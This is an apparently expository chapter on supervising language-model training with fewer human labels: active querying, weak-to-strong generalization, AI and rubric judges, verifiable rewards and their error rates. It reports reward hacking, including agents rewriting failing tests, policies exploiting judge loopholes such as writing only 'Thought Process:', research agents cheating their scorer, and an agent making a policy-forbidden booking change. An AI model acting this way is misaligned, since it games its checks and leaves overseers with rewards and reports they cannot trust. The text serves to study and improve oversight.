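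Tools for reading a model's internal workings are improving, but they are noisy. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages over many positions in a text, and that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the result. Their new version mostly discards these positions and shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A model may therefore have represented a concept even if the old version showed no sign of it.

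### What a reader can infer

If a coding agent makes a failing test pass by rewriting it, the evidence a team finds determines what the team can conclude about why the agent did so.

| Finding | Reasonable conclusion | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning describes a plan to fool the grader | The plan probably drove the action, unless training rewarded such statements | Whether the agent does this elsewhere |
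| The reasoning describes an honest misunderstanding | Little, especially if training rewarded good-looking reasoning | Whether the agent wrote down what drove the action |
| A probe for reward hacking fires | The case deserves a closer look | Whether the pattern stands for cheating or for something that often accompanies it |
| Suppressing a feature linked to the grader stops the rewriting | The feature is part of the cause on these prompts | What the feature represents, and whether it matters on other tasks |
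| No tool finds anything | Little, unless the tools have caught similar known cases | Whether the tools can detect this reason at all |

Teams are most likely to misread the last row. A negative result is some evidence that the suspected cheat is absent if the tool has caught, for example, 18 of 20 similar cheats that were trained deliberately. Without such a record, a negative result means little.

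Neither kind of evidence can show that a model will act well in a situation nobody has examined, but both can suggest which situation to examine next. If the reasoning mentions only the user's needs but a probe suggests that the agent is tracking its grader, the team can write pairs of tasks in which satisfying the grader and helping the user require different actions, at about $50 a pair, and see which the agent does.

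## Getting more from fewer human judgements

Every check described so far needs human judgements, which are expensive, so developers try to learn as much as possible from each one. They save the most, as in the worked budget, by having people judge a small sample of outputs and a reward model score the rest.

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that agents can learn from human judgements of less than 1% of what they do in training. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. On standard robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

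They also compared human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Savings measured with simulated judges may therefore be smaller when people do the judging.

At the time, further savings seemed hardly worthwhile. The researchers estimated that about 5,000 Atari labels cost $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost $25. Today, 5,000 ten-minute judgements by an expert paid $100 an hour would cost about $83,000.

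### Learning from outputs that nobody has judged

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the general problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of its episodes, but it has to do well in all of them. It could ignore the episodes where it doesn't see the reward, but then it would learn very slowly.

One way to use those episodes is to learn which easily obtained signals predict the detailed human evaluation. The cleaning robot, for example, might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts it well, and later that visible dirt does too. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's quick answer no longer matches the detailed evaluation, so training discourages the trick. This works only if the detailed evaluation includes looking under the rug.

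Recent work applies the idea to mathematics, where a verifiable reward requires a known answer to each question. Without one, a common substitute is to have the model answer several times and reward the most frequent answer. Suppose the right answer is 15, but five attempts out of eight give 12. Training then rewards 12, so the model gives that wrong answer more often.

*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of questions with known answers to limit this. It tracked how often the model's attempts at each question matched the known answer or, if there was none, the majority answer. It trained on a question without a known answer only if that question's match rate changed over time in much the same way as the rates for questions with known answers. A model given 4,000 questions with known answers and 12,000 without did better than one trained on 45,000 with known answers.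 If each answer took an expert ten minutes at $100 an hour, 4,000 answers would cost about $67,000 and 45,000 would cost $750,000.

The selection step mattered in a smaller experiment with 1,000 known answers. Adding 3,000 unanswered questions without careful selection raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, whereas selecting among them raised it by 3.2. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also beat full supervision with 10% of the answers, by using differences between the model's internal representations of right and wrong attempts. *DE-Venus* (2026) compared several methods and had a similar result.

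The two models in *TraPO* also trained on different numbers of questions, so these experiments do not imply that extra correct answers do harm. The majority vote also requires a program that can tell whether answers match, so it would not work for essays or advice.

### Choosing which outputs to ask about

These methods usually take the set of labelled questions as given, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) points out. A team can also choose what to have labelled. Active querying means asking people about the outputs whose labels should teach the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues did it as follows:

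1. Train three reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the existing labels.
2. Collect about ten times as many pairs of outputs as people will judge.
3. Have each predictor estimate the chance that a judge will prefer the first output in each pair.
4. Show people the pairs on which the estimates differ most.
5. Add the new labels, retrain the predictors and repeat.

The usual measure of disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. The table shows invented estimates for three pairs.

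| Pair (first output, second output) | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, empty answer | 88% | 90% | 92% | 0.0003 |
| Short answer, long answer with sources | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.107 |
| Two wordings of the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose the team trusts the three predictors equally at first and then reweights them by how well they predicted the verdict. If a judge prefers the short answer in the middle row, the weights change from a third each to 7%, 33% and 60%. If the judge prefers the correct answer in the top row, each weight stays within about one point of a third. (The real method retrains the predictors instead of reweighting them, but the effect is similar.)

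The bottom row shows why the team should not ask only about the closest calls. All three predictors give even odds, so neither verdict would change their weights.

Disagreement is only a rough guide to how useful a label will be, and on some of the 2017 tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing at random. The method also tends to miss errors that all the predictors share. If they have all learned to score a confident falsehood above an honest admission of ignorance, they agree, and the pair is unlikely to be sent to a person. A team should therefore keep some randomly chosen pairs in every batch.

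Later methods estimate uncertainty differently. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) calculates it from the last layer of a single reward model, which avoids training several. The method also balances questions about uncertain pairs against questions about the strongest candidates. In a test on a simple mathematical function, an equal mix needed the fewest comparisons.

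A policy may also stop producing a kind of answer after a few unfavourable labels, and then nobody finds out whether the labels were right. To counter this, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus during training for kinds of answers that past comparisons have barely covered.

### A tenfold saving with simulated judges

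The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. This Google DeepMind team trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all the labels on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
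- Periodic RLHF collects labels in rounds of 25,600. After each round it retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the answers for the next round.
- Online RLHF adjusts both models after every 64 labels, so people always judge recent answers.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but also chooses which answers to ask about.

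In the last algorithm, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model estimate which answer in each pair a judge would prefer, and the algorithm sends a judge the pair for which these estimates vary most. The networks share most of their computation, so they increase the model's size by well under 5%.

For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.". Choosing between those two gives almost no information. A judge's choice is more useful for the highest-variance pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", because it shows which reading is right.

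With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At $1.30 a label, that would cut the cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000. The gain came from choosing better pairs, judging current answers, and changing the training signal. The signal for an answer is its predicted chance of beating a rival answer, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented performance from collapsing as training went on, as it had in earlier online methods.

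In this experiment, a reward model made the choices instead of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it chose at random with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulated choices therefore included random errors, but not the effects of fatigue, drift or circular preferences. The experiment also used this reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat the starting model, so the test could not reveal any mistakes the policy had learned from the reward model.

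Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. They got this figure by fitting a curve to each algorithm's results and extending both curves far beyond the data, for offline RLHF to about 5,000 times as many labels as in the experiment. They did measure the tenfold gain, at least for simulated judges, but a budget should not rely on the thousandfold projection.

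Using the method with real people would also require judges on call. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. Even if 64 people worked at the same time and gave one label each in two and a half minutes, the judging alone would take 13 hours. Each new batch would also have to wait for the slowest judge to finish the previous one.

### When random choice does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active querying, which means choosing which pairs of answers to label instead of picking them at random. They trained the policy directly on AI judges' preference labels, without a separate reward model. Active choice gave no consistent advantage across several small models and judges, and it made each round of choosing, labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. Their explanation for the lack of benefit is that a modern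 model's own answers are already varied enough for a random sample to be informative.

The two results are compatible because the methods choose pairs differently. Oh and colleagues selected the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap between the rewards implied by the policy, which are pairs the policy already separates clearly. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which a hundred estimates disagreed. They also report that methods without a reward model could not compete with their own. Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

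Active choice did help when training was unstable. With one judge, random choice lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general tests by an average of almost 10 points, because some runs collapsed. With active choice, its accuracy held steady.

A team can find out which case applies to it by collecting 4,000 labels on random pairs and 4,000 on chosen ones, training a reward model on each set, and comparing the two models' accuracy on a separate set of random pairs. The 8,000 labels cost $10,400, and the team can reuse them all in later training. Much smaller sets would be risky, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

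### Many weak labels or a few good ones

A fixed budget can buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice on yes-or-no questions in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They set imaginary prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one. A small language model that was often wrong produced the weak labels. A larger model trained on the weak labels first, then on the correct ones.

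| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With very little money, the team can buy only a few dozen correct labels, which are not enough to teach the task, so it is best to buy only weak ones. With plenty of money, weak labels add nothing. In between, a mixture works best. At $257, a mixture with 90% weak labels contains roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, and about half of the money goes on each kind. The weak labels teach the model roughly what the task is, and the correct ones then fix some of the mistakes.

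Active querying, which meant getting correct labels for the questions the model was least certain about, helped only in this middle range. It raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, which is within the margin of error, and made no difference at the other budgets.

The prices resemble those in earlier sections, where a ten-minute expert judgement costs about 13 times as much as a quick label. But the thresholds in the table may not apply to reward models, because Mallen and Belrose tested only yes-or-no classification and checked their results against known answers.

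Larger models also needed fewer correct labels. A model with 8 billion parameters did not reliably learn one set of exam questions from 256 or even 1,024 correct labels, while a model with 70 billion learned most of what it could from either number. If this trend continues, developers of today's much larger models should favour fewer and better labels, though Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on this weak.

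### Strong models with weak supervisors

Some work is too difficult for any available judge to label correctly, however much money is spent. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human judge. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. The researchers trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

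Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on flawed labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as the ceiling.

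The student can beat its supervisor because it learned a lot from its original training text. The labels only need to show which of its abilities to use, and scattered mistakes are harder to learn than the real pattern. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supervised it. An extra training term that favoured the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%.

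Results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred. There the student usually recovered about 10% of the gap. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the student would score only 62%.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some wrong answers. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the errors more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that a student should not train on flawed labels for too long, and that its success depends heavily on how good its supervisor is.

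AI agents have since improved on these methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding.

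*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains how several of the methods work. One estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example, combines each of the supervisor's labels with the strong model's own prediction, and trains on the result. It gives the strong model's prediction more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.

The 97% is probably too high. The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well. Some also cheated, though the researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. On the mathematics task, one agent ignored the supervisor and used the most common answer, which was usually right. The models were also small, with 0.5 billion parameters in the supervisor and 4 billion in the student. When the team tried the witness method on Claude Sonnet 4 with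 Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they drew out the large model's own opinions poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

These experiments differ from real oversight in two ways that make the results hard to apply. Calculating the share recovered requires correct labels, which are missing in the cases where a team would need the method. A small model's mistakes may also be harder to copy than a person's. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be good at predicting human behaviour, so they may learn to give the answers a human judge would give, including the wrong ones.

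### Learning a judge's mistakes with fewer labels

The techniques in this section assume that the labels are right on average, except for some weak-to-strong methods, which let a strong model's own predictions override its labels. If judges who never click on links favour answers with invented sources, active querying can teach the reward model the same preference sooner and at lower cost.

Oh and colleagues found that a poor judge can be badly misleading. When they trained policies on a weak reward model's judgements, that same model often rated the new answers above the old ones in more than 90% of comparisons, while accuracy on general tests could fall by more than 10 points. Actively choosing which pairs to judge did not reliably prevent this.

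Active querying can also make judging harder, because it removes the obvious pairs and people are least consistent on close ones. A team that measured its judges' error rate on random pairs should measure it again on the chosen pairs, by planting errors among them and repeating some with the order reversed.

The money saved can pay for better judges. If a team could replace 200,000 quick labels with 20,000, it would save $234,000, enough for about 14,000 ten-minute expert judgements. Experts could then check most of the remaining 20,000 pairs, starting with those where an error would be hardest to see.

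## Handing judgement to AI models, written criteria and automatic checks

Choosing carefully what people label can cut the number of human judgements in a training run tenfold. A developer can also stop asking people to judge individual outputs and use a model or a program instead. People still have to write the principles, criteria, answer keys or tests that the automatic judge applies, and find out how often it is wrong.

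### AI feedback guided by written principles

AI feedback means judgements by an AI model in place of a person's. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without any human labels about harm. They wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution. An answer got its reward as follows:

1. The researchers took a prompt that paid workers had written to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
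2. The policy wrote two answers.
3. An AI model read both answers and one of the principles, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. Its choice became a preference label.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, together with human labels about helpfulness.
5. The reward model scored new answers, and training continued as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels about harm. The earlier assistants often refused to discuss difficult subjects because their human judges had rewarded evasive answers. The new one explained its objections instead. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which probably helped the new assistant.

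People still wrote the prompts and principles, provided the helpfulness labels, and judged the result. The principles need the most care, because a few sentences replace tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way and suggested that a larger group should refine them.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI labels with human ones directly. Their AI judge read a text and two candidate answers, and the researchers recorded the probabilities that it would write "1" or "2" as its choice. Because the judge tended to favour one position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. If the judge gave answer A 80% in one order and 60% in the other, the label was 70% for A. A reward model trained on such labels then scored the policy's answers. People judged the trained policies:

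| Human verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer better than the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answer harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be chance. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

They also tried doing without the reward model. The AI judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gave 7 and 8 equal probability, the average would be 7.5, or about 0.44 after rescaling. This avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated, though the judge can still be wrong about new kinds of answer.

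### Rubrics scored by a model

Lambert describes how developers later used the same kind of AI judge to score rubrics . The judge decides whether an output meets each criterion, and a formula turns the decisions into a number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

reward = (weight of wanted criteria met + weight of listed faults avoided) ÷ total weight

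For the question about an unresponsive neighbour, suppose the rubric gives a weight of 4 to checking for a pulse, 4 to performing CPR and 2 to finding a defibrillator. It also lists one fault, offering the neighbour a drink, with a weight of 2. An answer that forgets the defibrillator but gets everything else right earns (4 + 4 + 2) / 12, or 0.83. An empty answer earns 2 / 12, or 0.17, because it avoids the fault.

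An expert has to decide which criteria belong in a rubric and how much each one matters. It helps to have a good reference answer when writing them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without one.

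### Verifiable rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. To check a mathematics answer, the program finds it in the output, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key. The output gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

A common training method then compares each output with others written for the same prompt. The training signal is the output's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58.

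Most open reasoning models now rely on rewards of this kind, according to Gupta and Joshi. The large orders for rubrics described earlier suggest that developers of the leading closed models also depend heavily on rubrics for work that no program can check.

Verifiable rewards depend on answer keys and checking programs that people write, and both contain mistakes. A simple program may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of correct answers written in a different form. Software tests tend to make the opposite mistake and pass wrong programs, because they cover too few cases. AI-written tests also contain mistakes, and in one study 62% of them rejected a correct solution. A proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and someone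 still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked in *Human or Synthetic?* whether a developer with a given sum should buy human preference data or generate synthetic data. They priced a human example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. The synthetic price covers a small model that wrote the prompts and both answers, and a larger one that judged each pair 32 times. At a cent per judgement, an AI judge could score all 1,024,000 outputs in the worked budget for about $10,000, compared with $1.3 million for quick human labels.

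They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on synthetic or human data costing $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000, and also on $13,000 of human data. At every matched budget, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and adding more helped little or did harm. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness (how often a judge preferred its answer to a reference answer) fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000.

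Results from human data kept improving slowly as spending rose. At $13,000, they passed the best result from synthetic data on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched the best result from synthetic data.

Matching the budgets means comparing very different amounts of data. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic examples but only 769 human ones, and reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned little from so few examples. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to spend $1,000, but it is a poor test of whether an AI's label is as good as a person's. The source of the human data also mattered. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models worse on helpfulness than before.

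The study's price for human judgement and its outcome scores are weaker than its other measurements. The $1.30 price comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and it covers labour only. The ranking stays the same at any price between $1.00 and $1.60, but an expert's judgement costs far more. The outcome scores came from an AI judge that may have similar preferences to the AI that labelled the synthetic data. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 66–78% of a small sample, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other.

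Mixing human and synthetic data did not help. Llama's win rate on summarisation was 52–56% when 95–99% of a $13,000 budget was spent on human data and the rest on synthetic data, compared with 59% for purely human data and 72% for purely synthetic data. Lee and colleagues also saw no gain from combining human and AI labels. The order may matter, because the mixtures that worked for Mallen and Belrose used weak labels first and correct ones afterwards, whereas Banerjee and colleagues put everything into a single training run.

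### How AI judges err

AI judges usually err by wrongly approving. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 conversations, and Im weighted the results to represent the full set.

The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, assessed whether the agent had handled each request correctly. It wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. People had marked about 43% as failures, and the judge passed about 92% of those, which is its false positive rate. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

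The labelled sample contained 11 such forbidden changes, and the judge passed all of them, even when given the policy document. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%, but it still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect.

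A rule without AI did better on this kind of error. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one had happened. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed two of the 55 good conversations. The rule cannot check whether a permitted change was the right one, and someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change. The two labellers were Im and a colleague, so the labels are less independent than they could be, though neither labeller saw any judge's verdict.

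Rubrics narrow the judge's task, but the judge still leans towards approval. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a panel of three leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly withheld credit for 6.8%. It typically gave credit wrongly when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or only hinted at a claim the criterion required.

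Those rates describe the policy before training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The whole panel rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a second, stronger judge from another model family grades the policy's answers every 20 steps. Teams can run this check cheaply, but it misses mistakes that both judges make.

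A better judge cannot make up for a rubric that leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that when Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including a given statement. The trained model had learned to include more statements, and its answers became more complete but also wordier and less accurate.

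### Why false approvals do more harm

If a question is so hard that only one answer in the group of eight is right, and the checker wrongly rejects it, all eight get 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If all eight are wrong and the checker approves one, that answer gets a signal of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Training then strongly reinforces a mistake, with no correct answer in the group to offset it.

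Reward errors do more damage if the policy can trigger the same error at will. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker for arithmetic problems approved any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Lv and colleagues found that random errors did far less harm to a Qwen model. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, it still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

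AI judges have unintentional loopholes of this kind. Some approve an answer consisting of a single colon. One policy, trained against a judge that gave higher scores to answers with a thoughtful opening, wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

False rejections still slow learning and can teach the policy odd habits. When a checker in one experiment rejected answers in English, the policy started answering in Chinese.

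### Correcting a reward for known error rates

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An AI judge looked at the final screenshot and decided whether the agent had finished the task. The corrected reward is

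corrected reward = (raw reward − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

where the false negative rate is the share of successes that the judge rejects. Suppose the two rates are 20% and 10%. An approval is then worth 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a rejection −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. A real success earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 on average, which is 1, and a real failure earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29, which is 0.

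Across three benchmarks, agents trained on corrected rewards succeeded 12.6 percentage points more often than untrained agents and 5.1 points more often than agents trained on the raw rewards. Why the correction helped so much is unclear. Within one training run, it shifts and stretches every reward in the same way, which in theory makes no difference on average, as Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge. In the group method described above, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread would cancel the correction unless engineers apply it after those steps.

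The formula also doesn't identify which approvals are wrong, so a policy that has found a phrase the judge always accepts gets a reward of 1.14 every time. The rates have to be estimated from labelled outcomes. The researchers set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks for this. Labelling those 2,520 outcomes at $1.30 each would cost about $3,300. The rates change as the policy does, so the team has to pay for new labels later in the run. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

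### People auditing AI graders

Developers often propose letting an AI grade everything and having people check its work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well people check an AI's grades. Their AI grader scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing, and explained each score. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored the videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors.

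The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They noticed unearned praise more often (51%) than unearned criticism (40%).

These rates are worse than they seem when most grades are right. Suppose an AI grader gets 100 grades wrong out of 1,000. Auditors like these would flag 44 of the wrong grades and 90 of the right ones. If the team reversed every flagged grade, it would have 146 wrong grades instead of 100. Somebody with more time should therefore take a closer look at the flagged grades.

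The grader also caught an error that all 12 experts had accepted, in which the narrator of a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. After the experts saw the AI's comments, their average error on unaltered scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of that gain may come from practice, because no comparison group rescored the videos without the AI.

### The case for substitution and the case for people

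AI judges are much cheaper and faster than human judges. In the worked budget, an expert panel needed about 171 hours for every training step, while a developer can run thousands of AI judgements at once. AI judges also spare people from reading abusive material all day, and a short list of principles is much easier to inspect than 50,000 labels.

Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows that, because an AI judge's scores vary from call to call, repeating calls mainly on uncertain items gives the same accuracy with about half as many calls. But repetition doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently. Im's main judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Consistent mistakes are also easier to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues made a false approval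 occur only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect, since nine of them can be worth only about two independent votes. Wu also found that many AI judges accept a swapped preference under pressure, which is another reason not to treat their verdicts as settled. Checks by something trustworthy help, but they may have to be frequent. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, learning that would otherwise have stalled was only delayed when a correct checker was used on every tenth step, but preventing a collapse took a correct checker on every second step.

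Some judgements also involve values. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Labelling 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316, and classifiers trained on the AI labels did better. But GPT-5.2 labelled 22% of the comments hostile, while Qwen3.5 labelled 31% of the same comments hostile, partly because it was more likely to flag talk of border control and economic competition. Choosing a model therefore means choosing where to draw the line between criticism of a policy and hostility to a group, and the human labellers also disagreed about where it lies. The researchers could tell which model was closer to people's views only because people had labelled 1,200 comments for comparison.

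A developer can reasonably let an AI apply such a line millions of times, but the people accountable for the decision should draw the line and see the disputed cases.

### Choosing by task type

The choice depends mainly on how much of the designers' goal a program can check, and on who could tell if the judge were wrong.

| Task | Main source of reward | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check everything that matters, such as a numerical answer | Verifiable reward | Verify the answer key, try to fool the checker, read rewarded outputs |
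| A program can check part of it, such as code that must also be readable | Verifiable reward plus a rubric | Write criteria for the rest |
| Experts can list what a good result contains, such as medical advice | Rubric with a strong AI judge | Write criteria, including faults, and compare whole answers without the rubric |
| Quality is easy to recognise but hard to list, such as tone | AI preference labels | Label a sample and compare |
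| Reasonable people disagree about values, or a mistake could do serious harm | Human judgement, with AI sorting the cases | Decide the disputed and high-stakes cases |

Some evidence supports combining signals, as in the second row. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

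Before handing any task to an automatic judge, a team should have well-informed people judge a few hundred of the current policy's outputs, then compare the two sets of verdicts, counting false approvals separately. As a rough standard, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The team should repeat the comparison during training. If even well-informed people cannot judge the outputs, the comparison is useless, and the team has to help them judge better before it can safely replace them.

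## Helping human judges with critiques, debate and divided tasks

When even well-informed people cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, a team can have an AI do some of the checking while a person still gives the verdict. The AI can point out flaws, argue against another AI in front of the judge, or help with a task that the team has split into smaller parts.

### Why checking may be easier than producing

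All of these methods assume that checking a piece of work takes less skill than producing it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*: confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one. Someone who would not have found the faulty line in a thousand lines of code can run the program on an input that a critic names and see it fail.

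There is some evidence for the assumption. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that models which solved 60–74% of a set of programming and logic problems correctly classified 76–91% of solutions as right or wrong. The comparison makes checking look easier relative to solving than it is, since guessing would classify about half the solutions correctly but solve almost none of the problems.

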